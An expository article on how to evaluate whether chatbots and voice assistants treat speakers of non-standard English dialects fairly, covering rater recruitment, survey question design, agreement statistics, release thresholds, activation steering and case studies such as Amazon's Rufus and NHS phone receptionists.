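Without the list, Phi-4 failed to detect most of the dialect that the northern speakers heard. With it, Phi-4 detected dialect more often in every variety, including Australian English, where the speakers saw no clear difference. Counting features evidently differs from recognising a dialect. Painter and colleagues also found this in training, where the method that produced the most eWAVE features did not produce the text speakers judged most dialectal.

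The human figures are also a weak standard. Each comes from at most 50 judgements, and the two Australians agreed barely more than chance would predict. With only two raters, researchers can't tell whether one was careless or whether Australians really disagree. Two people can't represent a community's reactions, though they can catch an obvious blunder such as "thou".

Even a model that judged dialect perfectly could not establish how a reply makes people feel. It might learn to predict their feelings, but researchers would need new ratings from speakers to check its predictions. Models are best used to sort thousands of replies so that people can concentrate on the suspicious ones. People should also read a random sample of the replies that the model passed, to find the kinds of problem it misses.

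### A study of Nigerian English

Suppose a company wants to test a customer-service chatbot before releasing it in Nigeria. It could run the following study.

The main raters are adults who grew up in Nigeria, live there and use English in daily life. A Nigerian research firm recruits them, partly from the company's own customers. It sets quotas for age, region, education and first language, including languages other than Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa. Volunteers describe their background, write a short message and take a brief phone call from a Nigerian interviewer, but they don't take a grammar quiz. The company pays them the same hourly rate as the British participants.

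The raters form two groups, writers and readers. In the first session, the writers see six problems, such as a double charge, a locked account or a late delivery, and write to the chatbot as they would to any company. The problems are in note form so that the writers don't copy full sentences. The messages leave out names, places and currencies, which could reveal the writer's country even if the dialect didn't.

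A second Nigerian then rewrites each message in Standard British English, and a third checks that the meaning and tone are unchanged. For example, "The equipments I ordered have not come" becomes "The equipment I ordered has not come". The editors leave rudeness, abbreviations and missing punctuation as they are. The researchers analyse messages in Nigerian Pidgin separately because chatbots may treat Pidgin differently, as Kou and colleagues found.

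The chatbot answers both versions of every message, and answers the original a second time with an instruction to use light Nigerian English. The Nigerian raters for *DialectLLM* preferred a restrained local style to a heavier one in 91 per cent of pairs, but they did not have the option of a plain standard reply, which this study would give its raters.

| Raters | Message on the screen | Message the chatbot answered | Style of reply |
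|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian writers | Their own | Their own | Default |
| Nigerian writers | Their own | Standard version | Default |
| Nigerian writers | Their own | Their own | Light Nigerian English |
| Nigerian readers | Another person's original | The original | Default |
| Nigerian readers | Standard version | Standard version | Default |
| British readers | Standard version | Standard version | Default |

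In the second session, the replies appear in random order. The writers know from the consent form that some replies answer an edited version of their message, but not which ones. They see their own words with every reply, so any consistent difference between the first two rows must come from the replies. With the readers' ratings, the researchers can split the gap between Nigerian and British customers as described above. Comparing the writers' scores with the Nigerian readers' scores for the same replies shows how much a bystander misses or exaggerates.

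The British readers speak Standard British English, live in Britain, and match the Nigerian readers in age and education. Standard British English is a better comparison than SAE because Nigerian spelling is closer to it.

Before the second session, two Nigerian staff members read all the replies and withhold any that contain slurs or threats. The researchers count each withheld reply as a serious failure of the chatbot. Raters can skip any other reply and still receive full pay.

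Finally, some of the writers spend ten minutes in a live chat to get one of their problems solved. The researchers look for people who drop their Nigerian English after a misunderstanding, and ask them afterwards why. They don't compare average ratings from these chats, because every conversation is different.

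## Wording the questions and analysing the answers

Raters may understand a question such as "Was this reply demeaning?" in different ways. One may think of insults, another of a patronising tone, and another of a wrong answer that wasted their time. An average of their answers would be hard to interpret.

For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people who test language systems for representational harms, mostly at technology companies. All of them had rejected published tests that didn't fit their needs. One had examined a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many of the samples merely contained gendered words. The same person complained that a test leaves you with a number and no way to answer the question "when will this number become problematic?"

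### Defining "demeaning"

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) recommends a procedure that social scientists use for contested ideas such as democracy. Researchers begin with the background concept, which is everything people might mean by a word. They narrow it to an explicit definition, called the systematised concept. They build an instrument, such as a questionnaire with a scoring rule, only after defining the concept, and then measure with it. Wallach and colleagues think machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Writing down the definition lets dialect speakers dispute it before anyone builds the instrument.

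Their main example is text that demeans social groups. They suggest counting patterns, such as comparisons of a group to animals, and adding up the counts. This measures what a system writes, but perceived harm is a reader's reaction, so it needs a different definition. A linguist can recognise a sentence that treats a group like children even if nobody minds it, but has to ask the customer whether they felt treated like a child.

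The questionnaire used by Fleisig and colleagues mixes the linguist's task of judging the text with the speaker's task of reporting a personal reaction. Raters judged how far a reply reflected "demeaning ideas", which is closer to the linguist's task, but were not asked whether they felt demeaned. A rater could recognise a demeaning idea without feeling demeaned by it.

For the study of Nigerian customers, a workable definition might be that a reply is demeaning to the extent that the customer who wrote the message feels treated as less capable or less worthy of respect than other customers. This definition excludes slow replies, wrong answers and refused refunds, which the company can ask about separately.

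Researchers then need questions that cover the different ways a reply could do this. The patterns that Corvi and colleagues list under demeaning suggest several:

- Did the reply talk to the customer like a child?
- Did it treat the customer's English as a problem?
- Did it treat the customer as an outsider?
- Did it praise the customer for something any adult can do?

Patronising praise is easy to overlook because it sounds kind. Wallach and colleagues describe a project whose list of demeaning patterns left out calling disabled people "inspirational". A Nigerian who has spoken English since childhood might likewise find "Your English is excellent!" demeaning.

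Several questions also give a steadier score than one, because any single answer is partly accidental. A rater may misread a word or click in the wrong place. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not accidental. If one question has a reliability of r, the average of k equally good questions has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.5, four questions give a reliability of 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. The formula assumes that the random errors in the answers are unrelated. Four paraphrases of one confusing question would not help much, because a rater who misunderstood one would probably misunderstand them all.

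### Writing the questions

A leading question suggests its own answer. For example:

*How much did the chatbot talk down to you because of your English?*

This takes for granted that the chatbot talked down to the customer and supplies the reason. A better version is:

*Which is closer to your view? The reply treated me as a capable adult. / The reply talked down to me. / I can't tell.*

People who choose the second answer can then say whether it did so a little, somewhat or a lot. The better version doesn't need to mention English, because the researchers can find out whether dialect was the cause by comparing the scores for replies to the dialect and standard versions of the same message.

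The better version also avoids asking people whether they agree with a statement. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, warns in its guide *Writing Survey Questions* that some people tend to agree with whatever statement they see, and that less educated people do so more often. It recommends asking people to choose between two statements instead. Sandoval and colleagues used agreement scales when they asked whether a text made fun of Black speech. The tendency to agree should not much affect their comparison of real and generated text, but it could make both look more mocking than people found them.

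The guide also advises against double-barrelled questions, which ask about two things at once. Fleisig and colleagues asked raters about demeaning ideas regarding a type of English "and/or the people who speak that way". A reply that calls a message hard to follow may demean the English, while one that assumes the writer is poor demeans the person. Raters scored both problems under the same question, so a developer can't tell from the score which one to fix.

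Researchers can lead raters through the consent form as well as through the questions. In the same study, the researchers wrote in the consent form that they were looking for stereotypes and "any other demeaning content". Researchers have to warn raters that they may read something offensive, but they could do so without naming the result they expect, and explain the full purpose afterwards.

Questions about the rater can have a similar effect. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), a study of how people label misogynistic tweets, left demographic questions until the end because asking them first can make people more conscious of their identity and change their later answers. Fleisig and colleagues asked about race and upbringing before the ratings. A study of dialect has to establish which dialect people speak before admitting them, but it can ask some days before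 the ratings.

Even the layout of the questions affects the answers. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 Americans to five layouts for labelling the same 3,000 tweets. When people could tick "hate speech" and "offensive language" on one screen, they labelled 51.6 per cent of tweets offensive. The figure was 59.0 per cent when they labelled all their tweets for offensive language first and then for hate speech. A company that changed its layout between two versions of a chatbot could mistake a difference of this size for a change in the chatbot. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), a follow-up that used seven language models as raters and 12 task designs, found that the models' labels also depend on the design.

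### Testing the questions on people

Before the main study, researchers can test the questions in cognitive interviews, in which people say what they are thinking as they answer. According to *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025), a paper on surveys of Google's engineers, researchers use these interviews to check whether people understand a question, can remember what it asks about, can fit their answer to the scale and feel comfortable giving it.

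A few interviews can improve a questionnaire considerably. *PREVis* (2024), a questionnaire about how readable charts are, dropped 11 questions and replaced "cluttered" with two clearer words, "crowded" and "messy", after interviews with 11 people. An interview might also have exposed a problem in the questionnaire by Fleisig and colleagues, which asked how condescending the response was "to the recipient of this letter". The sender of the original letter is the recipient of the reply, so a rater could easily think of the wrong person.

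The people interviewed should include those most likely to have trouble understanding the questions. For *The Serendiptionnaire* (2026), a questionnaire about lucky discoveries, researchers chose people with different levels of education and English. When someone paused for a long time, the interviewer asked whether the question was difficult. The researchers then revised the questions to bring people's interpretations closer to their own definition.

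Rewording a question to fit the researchers' definition is riskier when the subject is an insult. If Nigerian customers think "talked down to me" includes being called by their first name, the researchers may have learned something about condescension in Nigeria. They should consider changing their definition before they reword the question to exclude first names.

### Checking what the score measures

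Clear questions can still measure the wrong thing. For example, a customer who has just lost a refund may give the reply bad marks for everything. Construct validity is the extent to which a score reflects the concept it is meant to measure. Researchers have no list of correct scores for "demeaning" to check against, so they have to collect indirect evidence of validity. The table shows six of the checks that Wallach and colleagues describe, applied to the Nigerian study.

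| Type of validity | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Content | Nigerian customers can't think of an important kind of slight that the questions miss |
| Convergent | The scores broadly match those from another tested measure of condescension |
| Discriminant | A polite refusal scores better than a patronising approval |
| Hypothesis | Scores get worse when researchers insert a patronising sentence |
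| Predictive | People who felt demeaned are less likely to use the chatbot again |
| Consequential | Acting on the scores doesn't make the service worse for Nigerians |

The discriminant check is the most relevant to the lost refund. If a polite refusal scores as badly as a patronising one, the questionnaire is measuring disappointment. Wang and colleagues met a related problem in their research on image search when they asked people how harmful an error was to them personally and how harmful it was to society. The two sets of answers were almost interchangeable. People may have seen no difference or just repeated their first answer, but either way the second question added little.

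The consequential check is about what people do with the results. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a company that blocks any text its test identifies as demeaning, including replies to people who want help writing about discrimination they have experienced. A chatbot might likewise get excellent scores by refusing to discuss Nigerian English.

### Ratings, comparisons, comments and behaviour

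A rating from 1 to 5 is quick and shows roughly how bad a reply is, but people use the numbers differently. They often find it easier to say which of two replies is worse. In *Ruddit* (2021), a study of offensive comments on Reddit, annotators chose the most and least offensive comment from small sets. Each comment's score was the share of times they chose it as most offensive minus the share they chose it as least offensive. If a comment appeared in eight sets and annotators chose it as most offensive three times and least offensive once, it would score 3/8 − 1/8 = 0.25.

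Comparisons are good at detecting small differences between two versions of a chatbot, but they can't show whether either is acceptable. Raters asked to pick the most offensive of four replies have to pick one even if all four are courteous. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* therefore combines a comparison with a separate warning flag. Three AAE speakers read 200 openings of posts, each with one ending from an ordinary model and one from a model adjusted to follow the writer's dialect. They preferred the adjusted model's ending for dialect in 73 per cent of judgements and the ordinary model's in 10 per cent. They could also flag either ending as "exaggerated, forced, or like a stereotype", and flagged 5 per cent of the adjusted endings and 35 per cent of the ordinary ones. The comparison alone would not have shown whether the preferred endings were caricatures.

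Researchers can learn how a reply made someone feel by asking about particular emotions. Wang and colleagues asked about emotions from an established psychological questionnaire, including irritation and shame, and averaged the answers into one score. In studies of dialect speakers, it would be better to also report shame and irritation separately, because irritated users may blame the software while ashamed users may blame themselves.

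Free-text comments can explain a score and show when it has opposite causes. One Singaporean rater in the study by Fleisig and colleagues found some replies too formal and "a little robotic", while another complained about exaggerated Singlish. A developer who saw only a low average for naturalness would not know whether to add dialect or remove it.

A company should ask for comments before it asks about particular harms, because naming a harm suggests it as an answer. After the 2008 American election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was on a list of options, 58 per cent chose it, but only 35 per cent named it without a list. Similarly, a smaller share of customers will probably complain of condescension unprompted than will report it when asked. Neither figure is the true one, and the company should not compare them.

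#### Counting what users do

Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring behaviour too. Researchers could count how often people correct a system's output, type something because speech recognition has failed, or code-switch to the standard variety. These counts record work that a satisfaction survey can miss, and they don't depend on how people interpret a scale.

Correction rates need interpretation. Suppose users undo 12 of every 100 changes that a writing assistant makes, and after an update they undo six. The assistant may have improved, or users may have started writing in SAE, stopped noticing the changes or given up on fixing them. One of the people Cunningham and colleagues interviewed said that after several attempts at a sentence, "I might as well just do it manually". A fall in corrections suggests improvement only if people use the assistant as much as before and still write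 in their dialect.

Code-switching is harder to count because researchers need to know how a person would otherwise have written. They could compare a person's first message with one sent after a misunderstanding, or with a message to a friend that the person agrees to share. People also change their style for reasons unrelated to the software, so researchers need SAE speakers for comparison. Tracking dialect in ordinary customer logs could amount to guessing customers' race or nationality, which is a good reason to study only volunteers.

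### When one person's 3 is another person's 4

A Nigerian and a British rater who both give a reply 3 out of 5 for condescension may not have found it equally condescending, because the Nigerian may reserve 5 for outright abuse while the Briton uses it for mild rudeness.

One remedy is to define the points on the scale. In *D3CODE* (2024), 4,309 people from eight regions rated how offensive messages were, and half received a definition of "extremely offensive" that mentioned profanity and language meant to insult. This gives people a shared understanding of the top of the scale but leaves the middle open to interpretation. The definition would also work badly for rating condescension, since a polite reply can still treat a customer as a fool.

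Anchoring vignettes help researchers compare scores from raters who use the scale differently. Every rater scores the same few example exchanges, such as a courteous one, a slightly patronising one and an openly insulting one. The researchers then look at where each rater places the chatbot's reply among them.

| Exchange | Nigerian rater | British rater |
|---|---|---|
| Courteous example | 1 | 1 |
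| Slightly patronising example | 2 | 3 |
| Insulting example | 4 | 5 |
| Chatbot's reply | 3 | 3 |

Both raters gave the chatbot a score of 3, but the Nigerian rater found its reply worse than the slightly patronising example, while the British rater found it about the same. Comparing only the raw scores would not have shown this difference.

The method works only if both groups see the examples in the same way. If the patronising example shows someone correcting a customer's English, it may hurt Nigerians more than Britons, and the adjustment would then remove part of the harm the researchers want to measure. The examples should therefore not be about language. One could show a shop assistant explaining to an adult how to open a door. The company could then begin to separate differences in how Nigerians and Britons use the scale from differences in how much condescension hurts them.

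### Many ratings from few people

Fleisig and colleagues had about 14 raters for each variety, and each rater scored six of GPT-3.5's plain replies, which makes about 85 ratings per variety. Because these ratings are clustered by rater, they provide less information than one rating from each of 85 people would. A severe rater gives six severe scores, so the last five partly repeat what the first showed.

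The design effect expresses how much information is lost. If each person gives m ratings, and two ratings by the same person have a correlation of ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The correlation in this study is unknown, but 0.3 is a reasonable assumption. The design effect is then 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5, so the 85 ratings give as much information about the average as 85 / 2.5 = 34 independent ratings.

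Treating all the ratings as independent can change a conclusion. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, and the averages for two varieties differ by 0.4 points. If all the ratings are counted as independent, the margin of error for the difference is about 0.36 points, so the difference seems real. With 34 effective ratings per variety, the margin is about 0.57 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison between all eight non-standard varieties and the two standard ones is more secure because it draws on about 140 people.

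Adding raters works much better than giving the same raters more to read. If each of the 14 raters scored 12 replies instead of six, the effective number of ratings would rise only from 34 to about 40. Doubling the number of raters, with six replies each, would raise it to 68.

Clustering can also make a comparison more precise. If the same 14 people each score about six replies from each of two chatbots, a severe rater marks both chatbots down, and the severity cancels out when the researchers subtract one score from the other. If each person is equally severe on both and the correlation is again 0.3, the 85 ratings per chatbot measure the difference as precisely as about 85 / 0.7 = 121 independent ratings per chatbot would.

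Researchers don't have to work this out by hand. A mixed-effects model estimates the raters' habits along with the effect of interest. In its simplest form,

score = baseline + effect of dialect + rater's habit + reply's own quality + error

The rater's habit is how far that person tends to score above or below the others. The reply's quality matters because several people may score the same unusually bad reply, so their scores are clustered too. The model uses the variation between raters and between replies to calculate a realistic margin of error for the effect of dialect. A fuller version lets that effect differ from person to person, since some raters may react strongly to a change that others barely notice. Wang and colleagues used a mixed-effects model for their emotion scores.

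The model can't make up for people missing from the study, and with 14 raters its estimate of how much people vary will be rough. It also can't correct for a habit that a whole group shares. If Nigerians in general avoid the top of the scale, the model will include that in the difference between the groups, so researchers still need the shared examples.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually report how much raters agree as evidence that the labels are meaningful, but these figures can mislead when demeaning replies are rare.

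| | Rater B: harmless | Rater B: demeaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmless | 90 | 4 |
| Rater A: demeaning | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 of the 100, a raw agreement of 0.92. But two people who called nearly everything harmless would agree often even if they weren't reading. Several statistics try to correct for this with the formula

(agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Kappa is calculated as if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions, here 94 per cent harmless and 6 per cent demeaning. Chance agreement is then 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, so an observed agreement of 92 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.29. AC1 is based on the assumption that chance agreement is rare when one label dominates. Its estimate of chance agreement is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113, so the same ratings give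 an AC1 of 0.91.

The same labels therefore look poor or excellent depending on the statistic. If the raters had called half the replies demeaning and still disagreed on eight, both statistics would have been 0.84. Kappa falls sharply when one label is very common, an effect known as the prevalence paradox, so *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports AC1 instead. When its three AAE speakers checked 2,000 posts, AC1 ranged from 0.72, for whether the back-translation sounded like natural AAE, to 0.93, for whether the SAE version kept the tone. All three speakers gave the same answer for 80 per cent of the posts on the first question and 91 per cent on the second.

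AC1 is a sensible choice for checking texts that are mostly fine, but it is less useful for a study of harm, where the rare cases are the ones that matter. Of the ten replies in the table that at least one rater called demeaning, the raters agreed on only two. The AC1 of 0.91 mostly reflects their agreement about harmless replies. Researchers should publish the whole table, or at least the number of replies that any rater called demeaning and how many of those the raters agreed on.

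### What to do when raters disagree

The eight disputed replies also affect the main result. The rate of demeaning replies is 2 per cent if both raters must call a reply demeaning for it to count, and 10 per cent if one rater is enough. Averaging the two raters' rates gives 6 per cent.

With three or more raters, researchers often take the majority's label. This makes sense for questions with a correct answer, such as whether the chatbot understood that "been told" meant the tenant had told the landlord long ago. A majority vote removes careless clicks and gives engineers a single label for each reply, which is easy to use. Sometimes the exact rule hardly matters. In the AAE audit, the six models ranked the same whether the researchers calculated scores from posts that most of the speakers found natural or only from posts that all three did.

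A majority vote can hide perceived harm. If three of ten customers feel insulted by a reply, the majority label is "harmless", but the company has still insulted three customers. If all three are over 60, or come from the same region, their answers are evidence about a group that the rest of the panel doesn't represent. Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should not treat disagreement between people as a flaw and average it away, though they admit that they favoured the majority themselves when they counted an object as stereotyped only if more than half of the people asked said so.

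Keeping every disagreement also means keeping some noise. Researchers can estimate how much by showing raters a few of the same replies again a week later. A rater who gives the opposite answer the second time was probably unsure or inattentive. If the three customers who felt insulted the first time feel insulted again, their disagreement with the other seven is not just noise.

Researchers can also remove disagreement by accident when they screen out careless raters. *Ruddit* discarded all the work of anyone who got fewer than 70 per cent of the test questions right. That is fair if the answers are beyond dispute, as in *D3CODE*, which used only undeniably inoffensive messages as test questions. But if the test includes a borderline reply, and the researchers who wrote the answer key didn't notice the condescension in it, they will dismiss the raters who did.

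## Testing a system before release

Ratings from dialect speakers can protect people only if a bad result can delay a release. A developer therefore has to decide which tests to run, in what order, and which results would stop the launch. It makes sense to run the cheapest tests first, since there is little point in paying people to judge the tone of a chatbot that can't interpret their questions correctly.

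### An audit in five steps

In 2025 Harvey and colleagues proposed a way to check whether a chatbot works equally well for people who write in different dialects. Auditors only need to be able to send the chatbot messages, so outsiders can run the check too.

1. Choose a target. Auditors can question the real chatbot by hand. They can also build a copy by giving a public language model the chatbot's hidden instructions, and then question the copy automatically.
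2. Collect prompts. These should be things people really ask that chatbot, ideally taken from its users.
3. Perturb the prompts. Auditors rewrite each one in several dialects and may add typos.
4. Collect the responses and define a good one. Refusing to answer is a failure in a shopping assistant but may be right for a tutor that is supposed to make pupils think.
5. Evaluate the responses by comparing their quality across dialects.

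Harvey and colleagues tried this on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, using example questions that Amazon had published. They used Multi-VALUE, the rule-based program, to rewrite the questions in AAE and in Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They put these versions and the SAE originals into four forms: as written, in lower case, without punctuation, and with typos. This gave 720 prompts, 30 for each combination of variety and form, which they entered by hand in Amazon's app. They marked whether each response was wrong and whether it was unsure, for example because it asked for more details.

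Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to questions in AAE, Indian English and Singaporean English than to questions in SAE. It also gave unsure answers more often in Indian and Singaporean English. The clearest pattern involved the missing copula. When product questions contained the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got 6 of 108 wrong (6 per cent). When the verb was missing, as in "This jacket machine washable?", it searched for other products instead of answering in 25 of 36 cases (69 per cent).

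Each question had 24 forms, so those 144 prompts were probably versions of six questions, and the 69 per cent may not hold for others. The cause may be that a question without a verb looks like the keywords people type into a search box, which a shopping assistant would reasonably treat as a search. If so, Amazon could fix much of the problem by training Rufus on questions like these.

The researchers also built a copy of Rufus from GPT-4o-mini and instructions that a website presented as Rufus's own. They sent it 1,620 prompts. On the prompts that both received, the copy and the real Rufus matched more than 90 per cent of the time on whether the response was unsure. If unsure responses were rare, this is weaker evidence that the copy resembled Rufus, because two unrelated chatbots would also match often. The copy had no access to Amazon's products, so testing it could not have revealed the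 wrong answers about jackets.

An audit like this is cheap and can point engineers to a particular grammatical feature, but it can't show how a failure feels to the user. One AAE speaker might not mind a page of unwanted jackets, while another might feel stupid. The researchers also counted an answer about a product as correct if it pointed to the relevant text on the product page, so a condescending answer could still have been counted as correct.

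The rewritten prompts are another weakness. Multi-VALUE left many of the Chicano English questions unchanged, so the Chicano English score partly measures performance on SAE. Harvey and colleagues say that audits using machine-generated dialect can show bias against AAE text but not bias against Black Americans. They also warn developers not to replace people with dialect-generating programs when building a chatbot. An outside auditor may have no affordable alternative, but a company can pay speakers to write the prompts.

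### From the audit to a live trial

A developer could follow the audit with four more stages.

| Stage | What it should reveal | What should stop or reverse the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated audit | Whether answers are equally correct across dialects | A clear gap in correct answers |
| Interviews | Which failures matter to speakers | A serious failure that the planned tests don't cover |
| Ratings by native speakers | How replies make people feel | A rating gap or a rate of severe replies above the limit |
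| Live trial | What happens when people depend on the system | People giving up or being unable to reach a person |
| Monitoring after release | Whether the service gets worse or excludes people | Any of the above |

Interviews come before the ratings because they can change what the developer measures. For example, in *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), a report by the patient watchdog Healthwatch Doncaster on AI phone receptionists in South Yorkshire, England, the most common complaint was that the receptionist, usually called Emma, couldn't understand Yorkshire accents. When Emma fails to understand a word, it asks the caller to spell it, sometimes with the phonetic alphabet ("M for Mike"). This is a sensible precaution, since a misheard medicine name could lead to a patient getting the wrong drug. But most people can't spell their medication, and the callers who have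 to try are mainly those with strong accents or names uncommon in English. An engineer might count a correctly spelled medicine as a success, even though the callers experience the spelling as a test that other people don't have to take.

People mostly contact a watchdog when something has gone wrong, so the report can't show how common these problems are. Interviews have the same limitation, so the ratings have to follow them.

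In the live trial, a small share of customers use the system for real problems, with an easy way to reach a person. The developer should also watch what happens outside the conversation. Raters reading transcripts would not have predicted what happened at one surgery, where patients who couldn't use Emma began queuing at the door before eight in the morning and took the same-day appointments. Callers who had answered Emma's questions found none left. Patients blamed the receptionists, and the surgery responded by ending same-day bookings in person, which removed the one route that had worked for people who couldn't manage the phone. The surgery has since turned Emma off.

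Another surgery in the same report is doing well with the system, so success at one surgery does not guarantee success at another. Healthwatch Doncaster attributes much of the difference to whether someone at the surgery reads the output, reports mistakes and checks the corrections. It describes this work as realistically a full-time job.

Monitoring has to include the people who give up. One patient in serious pain could not make the system understand her. The call ended with advice to go to an emergency department, and she hung up in tears. The surgery counts that call as answered. Its complaints also no longer include patients who have moved to a different surgery. A company could include such people by counting conversations that end without a solution and contacting a random sample of those users. It should also repeat the ratings after any major update, because a new version may respond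 differently to the same message.

QuantumLoopAI, the company behind Emma, says that callers can ask for a member of staff at any time and that more than 90 per cent of them notice a better service, according to Tech Times UK's *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents* (2026). The complaints are consistent with this figure. One surgery in the Doncaster report has over 16,600 patients, so a tenth of them would be more than 1,660 people. That tenth could include most of the patients with strong accents if the system works badly mainly for them. A survey could also miss callers who hung up early, though the article does not describe how the company collected its figure.

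### Setting limits in advance

Setting limits before seeing the ratings makes it harder for a team to justify a bad result, since a team that has spent a year on a chatbot can find reasons to accept almost anything. One limit should be the largest acceptable rating gap. In the study of Nigerian customers, the company might decide that replies to Nigerian English can score at most 0.3 points worse for condescension, on a 1-to-5 scale, than replies to the standard versions of the same messages.

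Suppose the ratings show a gap of 0.2 with a 95 per cent margin of error of 0.15. The true gap could plausibly be as large as 0.35, so the chatbot should not pass yet. If the company recruits more raters and finds the same gap with a margin of 0.08, the largest plausible gap falls to 0.28, and the chatbot passes. This rule gives a company that wants to release quickly a reason to run a large enough study.

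A rule that lets a chatbot pass unless the gap is statistically significant would reward developers for hiring very few raters, because fewer raters mean a wider margin of error. A gap of 0.5 with a margin of error of 0.6, for example, is not significant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September, describes a drop in how well the model handled hateful requests with images as "not statistically significant". That description is reasonable, but it means only that chance could explain the drop, and it doesn't rule out a drop large enough to matter.

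The company also has to justify the 0.3. It could show Nigerian customers the courteous and slightly patronising example exchanges used to compare raters. If they rate the two a point apart, a gap of 0.3 is nearly a third of that difference, and they can say whether they would accept it. The company also needs a maximum score for each group, or it could close the gap by making the system ruder to British customers, much as GPT-4's imitations narrowed a gap by treating speakers of the standard varieties worse.

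### Rare but severe replies

Occasional demeaning replies barely change an average score. If one reply in 200 scores 5 for demeaning content instead of 1, the average rises by only 0.02. The test therefore needs a separate limit on how many replies can be severely demeaning.

Suppose native speakers read 300 randomly chosen replies and find none demeaning. The true rate, p, may still be above zero. If the replies are independent, the chance of finding none is

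(1 − p)³⁰⁰

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a chatbot gives no demeaning replies in 300 tests, its true rate of demeaning replies could still be as high as about 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than one time in 20. For a chatbot that sends a million replies a day, a rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 demeaning replies daily. With more tests, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

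| Replies read, none demeaning | Upper bound on the rate | Possible demeaning replies per million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

These are upper bounds, and the true number may be far lower. They apply only to the kind of user in the test. Suppose 20,000 of the million daily replies go to people writing Nigerian English. If 300 test replies to such users include no demeaning ones, the upper bound is 1 per cent, or 200 demeaning replies a day to them. This bound is too low if raters miss some demeaning replies. If they notice only half, it doubles to 2 per cent. It is also too low if the 300 replies answer only a few different messages, because the replies are then not independent.

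A rule that allows no demeaning replies in 300 tests also doesn't reliably separate good systems from bad ones. A chatbot that demeans one user in 1,000 would fail 26 per cent of the time, while one that demeans one in 200 would pass 22 per cent of the time. A company should first choose the rate of demeaning replies it can defend to its customers, then work out how many replies people have to read.

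Testers can find bad replies faster by using messages likely to provoke them, but they can't use those messages to estimate how often bad replies occur. OpenAI built its own safety tests from difficult conversations and warns that their error rates do not represent ordinary use. A company needs a random sample of ordinary messages to estimate how often its chatbot demeans people, and it also needs difficult messages to learn how severe the demeaning replies can be.

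### Testing the fix

After engineers change a chatbot that failed, the new version needs the same human test, because a fix can replace one harm with another. For example, telling a model to match the user's dialect reduces silent correction but can produce caricature.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, the audit that found six models switching to SAE, also describes a repair called activation steering. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers gave each model 7,000 pairs of openings in AAE and SAE, subtracted the SAE activations from the AAE ones, and averaged the differences. This average gives a direction in which the activations move when the text is in AAE rather than SAE.

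They then had to choose where to apply it. They disrupted the AAE words in an opening by adding random noise to the numbers representing them, then restored the original activations at one layer at a time. The four layers where this did most to bring back a preference for the AAE ending became the targets. While the model is writing, a program changes the activations in those layers:

new activations = old activations + β × w × direction

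Here β sets the overall strength, and w is larger for layers that mattered more in the previous step. The model needs no retraining, and setting β to zero switches the effect off.

In multiple-choice tests, steering raised the share of AAE endings that the models chose after AAE openings by 18 to 24 percentage points, to between 50 and 66 per cent. It changed their choices after SAE openings by less than three points. But too much steering made Phi-4 worse at matching SAE openings. At full strength, the model chose the SAE ending 68 per cent of the time, down from 89 per cent without steering.

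These scores don't measure whether the steered text sounds like a real person, since a model that put "ain't" in every sentence might also score well. The researchers therefore had three AAE speakers compare endings from steered and unsteered models without knowing which was which. The speakers mostly preferred the steered endings for dialect and flagged far fewer of them as exaggerated or stereotyped. They also found that the steered ending followed more naturally from the opening in 63 per cent of judgements, compared with 11 per cent for the unsteered one.

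The number of flags on unsteered endings is surprising because the unsteered models' usual fault was to write SAE. Perhaps they imitated AAE badly when they tried it, but the researchers don't explain the difference. The models' scores for matching dialect would not have revealed it.

The comparison is promising, but a company would need more evidence before a release. All three raters belonged to the research team. They were told to judge which ending matched the writer's style, not which they liked better, so their answers don't show that AAE speakers want a system to write in AAE. They also saw only posts that began in AAE, whereas the method as described changes the activations whatever the user writes. SAE users, or white Southerners whose dialect shares some features with AAE, might get AAE they didn't ask for. The automated tests suggest that this is uncommon for SAE users at moderate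 strength, but the researchers didn't ask any SAE users to read the results.

### Trouble found in use

Derby City Council, in the English Midlands, learned about a dialect problem from a radio programme. Its digital assistant, Darcie, answers the council's phone calls and questions on its website. Earlier in 2025, the council had invited residents to test an improved online version, and 73 per cent of those who responded were satisfied. In May it upgraded the phone version with generative AI and added nine languages, including Polish and Urdu. The council's announcement, *Council's digital helper Darcie gets next generation upgrade for phone calls*, mentions no test with Derbyshire speakers.

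In July, as Burke notes, a BBC Radio Derby presenter tried the assistant, Darcie, on air. According to the BBC's *Council AI helper struggling to grasp local dialect*, she has a strong Derbyshire accent, and Darcie misunderstood her several times. Councillor Hardyal Dhindsa acknowledged that Darcie had trouble with expressions such as "mardy" (moaning) and "duck" (a term of affection). He said the council's experts would teach it, and that it was successfully answering 58 per cent of calls.

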